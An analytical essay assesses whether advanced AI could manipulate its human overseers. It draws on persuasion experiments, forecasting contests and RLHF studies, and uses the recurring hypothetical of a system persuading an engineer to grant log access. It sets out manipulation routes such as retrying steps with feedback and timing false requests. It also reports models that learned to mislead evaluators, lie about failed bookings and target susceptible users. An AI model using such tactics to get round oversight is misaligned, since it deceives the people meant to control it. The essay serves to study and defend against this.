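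The comparison between the GPT-4o versions can't show that persuasion depends on special training and has little to do with intelligence, because OpenAI did not disclose everything it had changed, and post-training can also improve a model's general abilities. The reward model gives cleaner evidence that a system can become a good deal more persuasive while its general ability stays the same. It raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, just by choosing among replies the small model could already write.

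Choosing the best of many replies is also a small version of the search that proponents of the manipulation argument expect a superintelligent system to make. It helped the commercial models much less, possibly because their replies were more alike and left less to choose from. The researchers think their method understates what such a search could achieve, because all the candidates at each turn followed the same broad strategy. Nothing in the results resembles Yudkowsky's rare message with an enormous effect, but a dozen or 20 candidates per turn would be very unlikely to include one even if it existed.

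Personalisation had less effect than Hinton's remarks about Facebook pages suggest. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it and, for some methods, nine details such as age and political party. No method added more than one point. This makes it less likely that a few personal facts would let a system control someone. It is weaker evidence about what a system could do with a year's record of one engineer's decisions.

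Facts mattered most. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between the study's conditions. Telling the model to use psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. A language model can produce relevant facts almost instantly, which gives it an advantage over people even if it understands the listener no better than they do.

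Many of the factual claims were wrong. An AI system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers judged 81 per cent of the study's 466,769 claims to be accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. The reward model also made the openly available models slightly less accurate. But the errors do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

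The most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Among people who disagreed at the start, the estimated shift was 26.5 points. Each conversation using this combination contained about 22 checkable claims, and 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate. An overseer who checked three claims at random would find at least one error about 65 per cent of the time. A more capable system might make fewer errors, since larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with the same post-training.

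These results concern political opinions, whereas the engineer would have to be persuaded to break a rule. The researchers also doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey, though their reluctance would protect an overseer less because reading the system's messages is part of her job. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift in opinion produced by GPT-4o remained.

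### The shape of the relation

Among the models tested so far, persuasiveness rises slowly with size and changes faster with training and instructions. The evidence doesn't show where the rise would end. All the models in the 2025 study predate GPT-5, so they are well behind current systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than expert humans, so the human messages in the earlier study did not mark the upper limit of persuasiveness. Newer systems differ from older ones in size, training and much else, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to general intelligence.

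If influence kept rising at the measured rate, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points would take roughly 800,000 times as much training computation. Better methods could achieve the same with far less, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how little size alone contributes. Slow growth could still matter if only a few people need to agree. Suppose engineers' willingness to grant access averages 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and they grant it above 80. About 2 per cent would do so without any persuasion. If the shifts from the political experiments carried over, which is doubtful, an average conversation would raise this to about 8 per cent and the most persuasive kind to about 17 per cent. With slow growth, premise 2 would hold, but premise 3 would depend on how many people the system could approach and how many of them had to agree.

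If influence instead levels off not far above today's best persuaders, superintelligence would pose little special danger through manipulation. The overseer would face something like a very good salesman who never gets tired, and a company could learn how well its controls work by testing them against existing systems. Researchers on human communication have proposed hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention these as one reason gains might stop.

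The results give most support to a third possibility, that influence depends heavily on training for persuasion. That would weaken the link between premises 1 and 2. A fairly small model could become dangerously persuasive long before superintelligence, as Altman predicted, and anyone able to retrain an openly available model could make one. But developers would also have some control over how persuasive a superintelligent system became. They could avoid training it to change minds, and they could measure its persuasiveness after every update.

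Bostrom would reply that a system good enough at AI research could do the training itself. But it would also need data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations in which people had reported their opinions, and there is no comparable dataset of engineers deciding whether to break a rule. A system deployed across thousands of companies could begin to assemble one from its own records, if its developers let it.

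## How AI compares with skilled human persuaders

Kobi Hackenburg, who led both of the experiments on model size, has since tested AI against people who persuade for a living or in competitions. His team published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* in June 2026 and revised it in November. The paper describes four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations, each with either a person or one of six AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. The researchers preregistered all four experiments by filing their plans before collecting any data, which kept them from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards.

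In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for an assigned position on one of ten British policy issues. As in the 2025 study of conversations, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking, and the researchers compared them with a control group, which here chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

Many earlier studies compared AI with members of the public who had little reason to try hard. In this study, the skilled persuaders could win bonuses of £1,000. The debaters chose their issues and researched them in advance. The canvassers, whose job is to win over strangers for charities and other causes, earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. The table shows how many more points AI moved people than each group did.

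| Human persuaders | Experience | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None required | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Won a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competed at world championships | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 5.9 |

The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, so AI was nearly twice as persuasive. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

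The human persuaders differed surprisingly little from one another. Elite debaters were only about 3.6 points better than people recruited at random, and the standard deviation between persuaders within a group was about 0.7 points. No individual did better than AI. Listeners evidently had room to change their minds further, so something other than the limit of persuasion was holding the debaters back. Without AI in the comparison, these results would have looked like good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that skilled people are already close to that limit.

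### AI at human speed

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what AI would have said at key moments. The researchers also added a restricted AI, which had to roughly match a debater's message length and the time a debater took to send each message.

Restricting the length took some work, because the models followed instructions about it only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day. If the target average is *E* words, and a model has averaged *M* words over the share *p* of conversations collected so far, the next request is:

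(*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*)

The target was 51 words. A model that had averaged 57 words halfway through would next get a request for 45, which would bring its final average to 51 if it complied.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
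| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The 6.0 in this table compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, whereas the earlier 4.6 pools several experiments. Coaching may have helped the debaters, but they still trailed AI by 4.1 points. The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, the best human group. The delay and the shorter messages, which were less than a fifth as long as the unrestricted AI's, were together enough to remove AI's whole advantage over them.

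The researchers suspected that longer messages worked because they contained more facts. They used an automated system to pick out every checkable claim a persuader made and look it up on the web. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

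Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, less than the number of all claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims left people feeling they had learned a lot, just as true ones did.

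This is good evidence that length and speed together produced AI's lead, because the researchers varied them deliberately. The evidence that the number of claims was the reason is weaker, because there were only thirteen groups and a persuader who makes more claims may also differ in other ways. Participants who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker, which fits this explanation, but they also felt about 7 points less understood.

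### Volume or insight

The tie counts against the view that greater intelligence brings greater influence. The models had read far more than any debater, yet they persuaded no better when both had the same number of words and the same time to send them. If the models had understood their listeners more deeply than people do, they should have kept some of their lead. On this reading, AI argues about as well as a good debater and its lead comes from writing faster, so the lead tells us little about what a more intelligent system could do.

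The researchers can't say why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Different arguments may also work on different people, so making more claims raises the chance of including the right one. If so, a system that could predict which argument would work on its listener could send that one and leave out the other 36. The restricted AI could make only a third as many claims, so it had reason to choose them carefully. It still lost about as much persuasiveness as expected from the drop in claims, so it apparently did not pick the ones most likely to work.

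Older contests give more mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. GPT-4 had no advantage in volume, because the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage and its human rivals wrote more. Without information about its opponent, it was not reliably more persuasive than a person. When it knew six facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the cases where one side did better. Human debaters who received the same facts were no more persuasive than those who didn't.

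That is the best evidence from these contests that AI can win by something other than volume, but it is not very strong. The human debaters were ordinary participants with no special incentive to persuade. The estimate is also imprecise. Replacing a human debater with GPT-4 and giving it facts about the listener raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 26 to 161 per cent. The original article also said that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that statement because of a calculation error. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07), so the experiment can't show that GPT-4 won because it knew about the listener. The much larger British study of 2025 found only a small benefit from personal information.

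Speed also can't explain AI's results in a test where people read finished messages. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants on vaccine mandates, election fraud and deportation. When GPT-4 wrote without pretending to belong to a party, its messages for a position were 3.0 points more persuasive than the consultants', and its messages against one were 2.4 points more persuasive. This advantage came from messages that suit the American right, such as those claiming that elections are rigged, while GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well on messages that suit the left. The pattern may be due as much to which consultants took part as to any general skill of GPT-4's.

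Experienced debaters have also faced an AI in a format closer to their own. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) matched 20 of them against Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five people judged every debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2 per cent and came 6th out of the 21 debaters on average score. With only 100 debates, its true win rate could easily have been ten points higher or lower. The judges rated it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about equal on most questions of substance, including how convincing it was.

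Together, the contests suggest that AI was already about as good as a skilled human, word for word, before the newest models appeared. They don't show that it was much better. This supports the critics' account of where AI's lead comes from, but the lead is still real. No human can write 294 relevant words in under a second, which takes knowledge and an understanding of what the other person has just said, as well as speed. The engineer would face the unrestricted system, so a contest at human speed understates what she would have to resist. If its messages contained 37 claims, checking them at two minutes each would take her about an hour and a quarter.

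A company could impose the same restrictions as the researchers. It might allow the system one request of up to 50 words at a time, with a delay between requests, and have it put the supporting facts in a form that software can check. The engineer would lose some useful explanations, and the restricted AI in the experiment was still as persuasive as a coached debater. But the restrictions would not depend on her ability to recognise manipulation, and the system could not get around the word limit by understanding psychology better.

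Making more claims would also help a more intelligent system less than AI's current advantage over humans suggests. In the fitted relation, persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as it did with model size. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, added 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. To gain another 2.6 points from volume alone, AI would need to make 74 claims in messages of nearly 600 words. Somebody who reads 250 words a minute would need more than two minutes for each message. AI already replies in under a second, so almost all of the delay would be reading time. A future system could become much more persuasive only by making each word more persuasive or by finding some other way to influence people.

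The models in these experiments may not have been as persuasive as AI could be. The researchers gave them instructions but no training in persuasion, and such training made models more persuasive in the 2025 study. In the policy experiments, every model also had to persuade by providing information. Humans used more varied approaches, and in 71 per cent of their conversations they said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Humans therefore had no obviously better method for AI to copy, but a more intelligent system might find one.

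### Donations and the passage of time

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The model had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

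Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Most of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts, because the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers.

The result shows that AI's advantage can extend from opinions to actions, which the earlier experiments left open. But the action was small. Participants were giving away part of a payment they had just received, whereas AppcoUK's real donors had given an average of about £36 each. The canvassers also had to type, without the voice and physical presence they might use on a doorstep. Research on political messages has found little benefit from using video instead of text, but nobody has run the same contest face to face.

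In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated their agreement a second time, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The table shows the effect among these people, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the later figures.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect after 5 to 10 months (points) |
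|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About a seventh of AI's effect remained, which is still impressive for a single 14-minute chat and makes it unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. AI's effect did not fade faster than theirs, although the researchers had thought it might because AI's long, rapid messages give people less time to think of objections. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new £1 decision made about four and a half months later.

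How much the fading matters depends on what the AI wants from people. The engineer has to agree only long enough to click the button that gives it access to the logs. But if the AI wanted allies in a long dispute with a government, as Christiano imagines, they would need to stay persuaded. It could try talking to them every week, but these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would build on one another or lose their effect.

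### When following bad advice costs money

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to deceiving people against their own interests. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions, each with two possible answers. They chatted with another participant or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, knowing that the advice might not be helpful. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned more when they succeeded.

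| Condition | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2 |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0 |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4 |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4 |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1 |

Claude's bad advice therefore reduced accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as a human's did. The human persuaders were ordinary participants from an online panel, so this does not show that Claude could have beaten a professional fraudster. They also wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Tests of whether this extra length explained Claude's success were inconclusive. Liu and colleagues found a clearer link between persuasive success and words of complete certainty, such as "totally". But in the later contest with the debaters, AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and still won, so confident wording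 is unlikely to be the general explanation.

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, and this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline occurred mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After staying at least 80 per cent confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, people followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. People did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. In a second study, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, showed the same decline and overall was not significantly more persuasive than humans.

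This suggests that people can learn to distrust an AI that misleads them, which is encouraging for oversight. But in the experiment, Claude had to argue for a wrong answer about half the time, at random. If a system made two hundred honest requests before a false one, the engineer would have seen no bad advice to learn from by the time the false one came.

### How the participants differ from an overseer

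The engineer's company has told her what the system may not touch, and she could lose her job for giving it access. The participants had no rule to follow and, at most, a small payment to protect. Her training and responsibility ought to make her harder to persuade, but the system could appeal to her responsibilities by warning that a delay would harm customers.

The engineer can also ask someone else, such as her manager, whom she has known for years and who can talk to her in person. In each experiment, the participant heard from one persuader before answering, and nobody argued the other side. The persuaders in the debater study were all strangers, and the researchers warn that AI's lead may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. But if the engineer has worked with the AI system every day for a year, she knows it well too, and none of the experiments lasted longer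 than one session on an issue.

Unlike the participants, the engineer knows she is dealing with an AI, but this may protect her less than one would hope. The researchers cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who thought it was human, although they may have guessed it was an AI because the arguments were good.

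The experiments also measure average shifts, which do not show how many trained overseers would give in. To find out, researchers would need to give real overseers a rule and a plausible reason to break it, then count how many break it.

### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *ai is not normal technology* claims that the evidence is already falsifying this prediction, and cites the GPT-4 debates. But those debates changed opinions rather than actions, and the human debaters had no training. The essay also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. If chatbots contributed to those deaths, the cases show that AI can lead people to harm themselves, but they don't test the prediction because they don't compare AI with trained humans.

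The debaters and canvassers were trained, and AI outperformed them by a meaningful amount. However, most of these conversations were about policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests that ask people to give a bonus to charity. In the quiz, people lost money by following Claude, but they did not realise they were losing it, and Claude's rivals were untrained. No experiment combines all the conditions in the prediction, so none has refuted it as worded.

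The argument behind the prediction, that trained humans are already close to the limit, has held up less well. For changing political opinions in a text chat, it was wrong by at least four points. Humans may still be close to the limit of what a given number of words can achieve, which fits the tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters. But the prediction was about what AI would be able to do, and did not require it to work at human speed.

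A better defence is that they made the prediction particularly for teams of people with simple automated tools. An elite debater takes about a minute and a half to reply with 54 words, so five or six of them writing parts of one message could match the length of AI's replies, though not their speed. A searchable collection of prepared facts would make them faster. In the contest with AI, each debater and canvasser wrote alone without such tools, could not paste in text, and could not start typing until the other person had replied. The researchers acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans down.

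## How far anyone can predict human affairs

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, which bears on manipulation. A system trying to get write access to its logs today has to guess how one engineer will answer one message. Being beyond its company's control next year would require many more guesses, including whom the company will promote and how the directors will react to an incident. If nobody can foresee such things, a brilliant long-term plan might fail about as often as an ordinary one.

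Some events depend on chance, and others on facts the forecaster can't get, such as what two directors said in private. People also react to forecasts. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will run out of money, depositors may rush to withdraw theirs and make the prediction come true, or the government may step in and make it false. A manipulative system could keep its forecasts secret, but it could not hide every action it based on them. If an engineer notices that the system's awkward requests always arrive at the end of her shift, she may start leaving them until morning.

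### Three-dimensional chess

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), used these limits to argue against the idea that humans will lose control of AI. They accept that AI may far outperform humans in many fields, but argue that intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. Sophisticated methods predict much better than simple ones over a short period, but both make more errors over longer periods, until the sophisticated methods do no better than a rule of thumb. Weather forecasts, for example, become random after about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

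Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to excel at work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as software or a bridge design. They doubt it would have much advantage in elaborate strategies that pay off only after years. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they compare AI with people who have AI tools. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. The second firm's only advantage is in long-term strategy, where they think superior intelligence helps least.

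Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and mayors about 0.6, while doctors scored 1.2. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent. The scores are weak evidence about foresight, because companies want many qualities in a chief executive and few people are exceptional in all of them. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms in the data.

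A reader commented that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that works. That is true, but the AI would have to recognise the strategy in advance, which requires foresight that Barak and Edelman think nobody can have. Otherwise it would have to try many strategies and survive the failures.

There is better evidence on how far ahead skilled people can predict. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Accuracy still declined with time, as Barak and Edelman would expect. Nobody knows whether a much more intelligent system could extend the range another fivefold.

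### Measuring the headroom

Researchers often measure forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared error of a probability forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of *q*, the score is (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. When the event's true chance is *p*, the forecaster can expect a score of:

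*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Better forecasting can reduce only the second term, which comes from the forecaster's own error. How much this could improve a person's score depends on the question. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, a perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on average and a person who says 0.6 would score 0.22, so perfection would improve the person's score by only about 5 per cent. If the true chance is 0.9 and the person says 0.7, the average scores are 0.09 and 0.13, and perfection would improve the person's score by 31 per cent.

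How well anyone can predict a person also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the engineer approves 70 per cent of requests. A colleague who knows only this can't expect a better score than 0.21. Now suppose she approves 95 per cent of the requests that arrive late in the day and 45 per cent of the others, and half of all requests arrive late. Someone who has noticed this pattern can expect a score of about 0.15. Some of what looked like chance to the colleague was due to missing information, which a system that has worked with her for a year may have.

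Forecasters disagree about how close the best humans are to the limit of predicting public events. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasting, thinks they may be very close. In the study, prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for films' box-office takings. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for example by capping what teams can pay their players. In the sports data, skilled forecasts beat always saying 50 per cent by 0.04 points on the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, the improvement was 0.13.

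Alexander thinks it is about 70 per cent likely that AI will go far beyond the best humans, but he expects limited gains in forecasting. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that later happened, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 per cent. He bases these figures on rough analogies with earlier advances, including computer chess. If they are about right, a plan that depended on many such events would be a gamble for even the most intelligent system.

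### AI against skilled forecasters

AI forecasters have improved quickly. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, while market questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

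These p-values mean the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is being compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute gives the same warning and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

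Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten that price by 11 August. Anyone could therefore do about as well as the leaders by copying the price, so a high rank is weak evidence that a system has good judgement of its own.

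Metaculus compares people and AI more directly, in contests between a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. Both teams answer new questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Asking about the future matters because *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome can leak into tests that use past events. In the table, a score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

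| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gaps between the Pro and bot teams in the last two seasons are small enough to be due to chance. Metaculus reports that in spring the teams shared 99 questions on subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The Pros did better on 64 per cent of them, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though there were too few of each to be sure of the pattern. Nine of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in spring, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four did so in summer. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected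 that AI could overtake the Pros by the middle of 2027.

On 5 September 2026 a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest that no AI had won before. Other bots came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told reporters that building it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars.

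The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches with the Pros, because the humans who enter are not necessarily the best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches. Top human forecasters also use AI for research, so the Cup did not strictly compare AI with people working without it. That makes the Cup a more interesting test of Barak and Edelman's view, because they had in mind an AI competing against people with AI tools. However, the Cup covers only about four months, and their argument is mainly about periods of years.

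AI has a much clearer lead in cost and speed. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. As in the persuasion experiments, AI's largest advantage is volume. A system inside the engineer's company could make thousands of forecasts about her colleagues, even if none were better than a superforecaster's.

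### The prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since trained human teams are roughly level with the best AI. But it looks less secure than it did in mid-2025, when the bots were far behind. The contests also mix geopolitics with business, health and technology, and none of the results is for elections alone, which were the example Narayanan and Kapoor chose.

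Humans and AI would tie if both had reached the limit of what anyone can know, but they would also tie if AI were about to pull ahead. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show which is true. If bots stay level with the Pros for several more years while AI improves at other tasks, that would be good evidence of a limit. If AI does pull ahead, people will probably argue about whether its lead is "meaningful". The improvement Alexander imagines, 4 to 12 points on an even bet, could be worth a fortune to an investor and still leave most of the future uncertain.

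### How much foresight manipulation needs

In most forecasting contests, entrants predict what will happen, but a manipulator needs to predict what would happen if it took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes a test about a year earlier in which AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the piece expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

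A manipulator can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct conditional forecast. Suppose the engineer approves nearly every request that arrives at night. If she does so because only real emergencies come up then, sending a false request at night would not make her more likely to approve it.

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much even at close range, pointing out how hard it is to convince a dog to give up a bone. But people do get bones from dogs, usually by offering something better and trying again if that fails. This takes very little foresight because the dog's reaction shows at once whether the offer has worked. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather three weeks ahead, but a ship's captain can make a three-week crossing by correcting her course every day.

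Suppose a manipulative plan has ten steps, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of correctly predicting what will work at each one. If it must fix the whole plan in advance, it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it can see each result and retry a failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 96 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 66 per cent, even though the system is no better at prediction.

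The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does not harm the plan. If half of the failures led someone to raise the alarm and stop the system, the plan would succeed about 28 per cent of the time. If every failure did, the success rate would fall back to 11 per cent. A company can therefore remove much of the benefit of feedback by making sure that people report strange requests, including those they refused.

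Feedback also has to arrive soon enough to be useful. The engineer replies within seconds, so the system can adjust its next message. If the system helped a sympathetic manager get promoted, it might wait years to learn whether this had loosened the company's controls, and by then many other things would have changed. Barak and Edelman's argument is much stronger against such plans than against a single conversation about the logs.

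Companies can also make themselves harder to predict. If a computer picks 10 per cent of requests at random for a thorough check, and the system can neither see nor influence the choice, it cannot work out which requests will go unchecked, however intelligent it is. A system that made 20 dishonest requests would have only about a 12 per cent chance that none of them would be checked.

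## How AI systems have treated the people who supervise them

Checking requests at random helps a company only if the checker can tell a bad request from a good one. Researchers have tested how well people do this after an AI system has learned what they tend to approve. In a few other cases, some simulated and some real, AI agents have pressured people who stood in their way.

### Training on approval

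Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training rewards the first model for answers the second one scores highly. This works well when people approve of the right answers, but it also rewards wrong answers that look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect using small models with about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and defended its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. To judge the model's work, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 university students who could program. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten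 minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training (%) | Wrong outputs accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
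| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models barely improved at either task, so the extra approval went mostly to mistakes. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after the training than on earlier ones, so they had not become lazy. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but after training they supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and their wrong programs were harder to read.

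A model of this size was far less capable overall than the students who checked its programs. It did not need to understand the students, because the developers' training process had already tried a huge number of outputs and kept the kinds that scored well.

People with more time would probably have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues also found that a model misled people far less often when it was trained on whether its answers were actually correct instead of whether people approved of them. But developers can train that way only when they already know the right answers, so they can't use it where they most need human judgement.

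Users' ratings carry an additional risk, because a model can learn about a user during a conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained another small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users it had booked a trip when the booking had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would give such responses a high rating.

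The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves, manipulated them, and treated everyone else appropriately. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also mostly missed the problem. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to steer users away from booking instead of lying to them.

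No real users took part, so the experiment shows what such training rewards but not how many people would fall for it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can't target their individual weaknesses. The engineer is more like a user in this respect, because a system trained on her own approvals could learn what works on her in particular.

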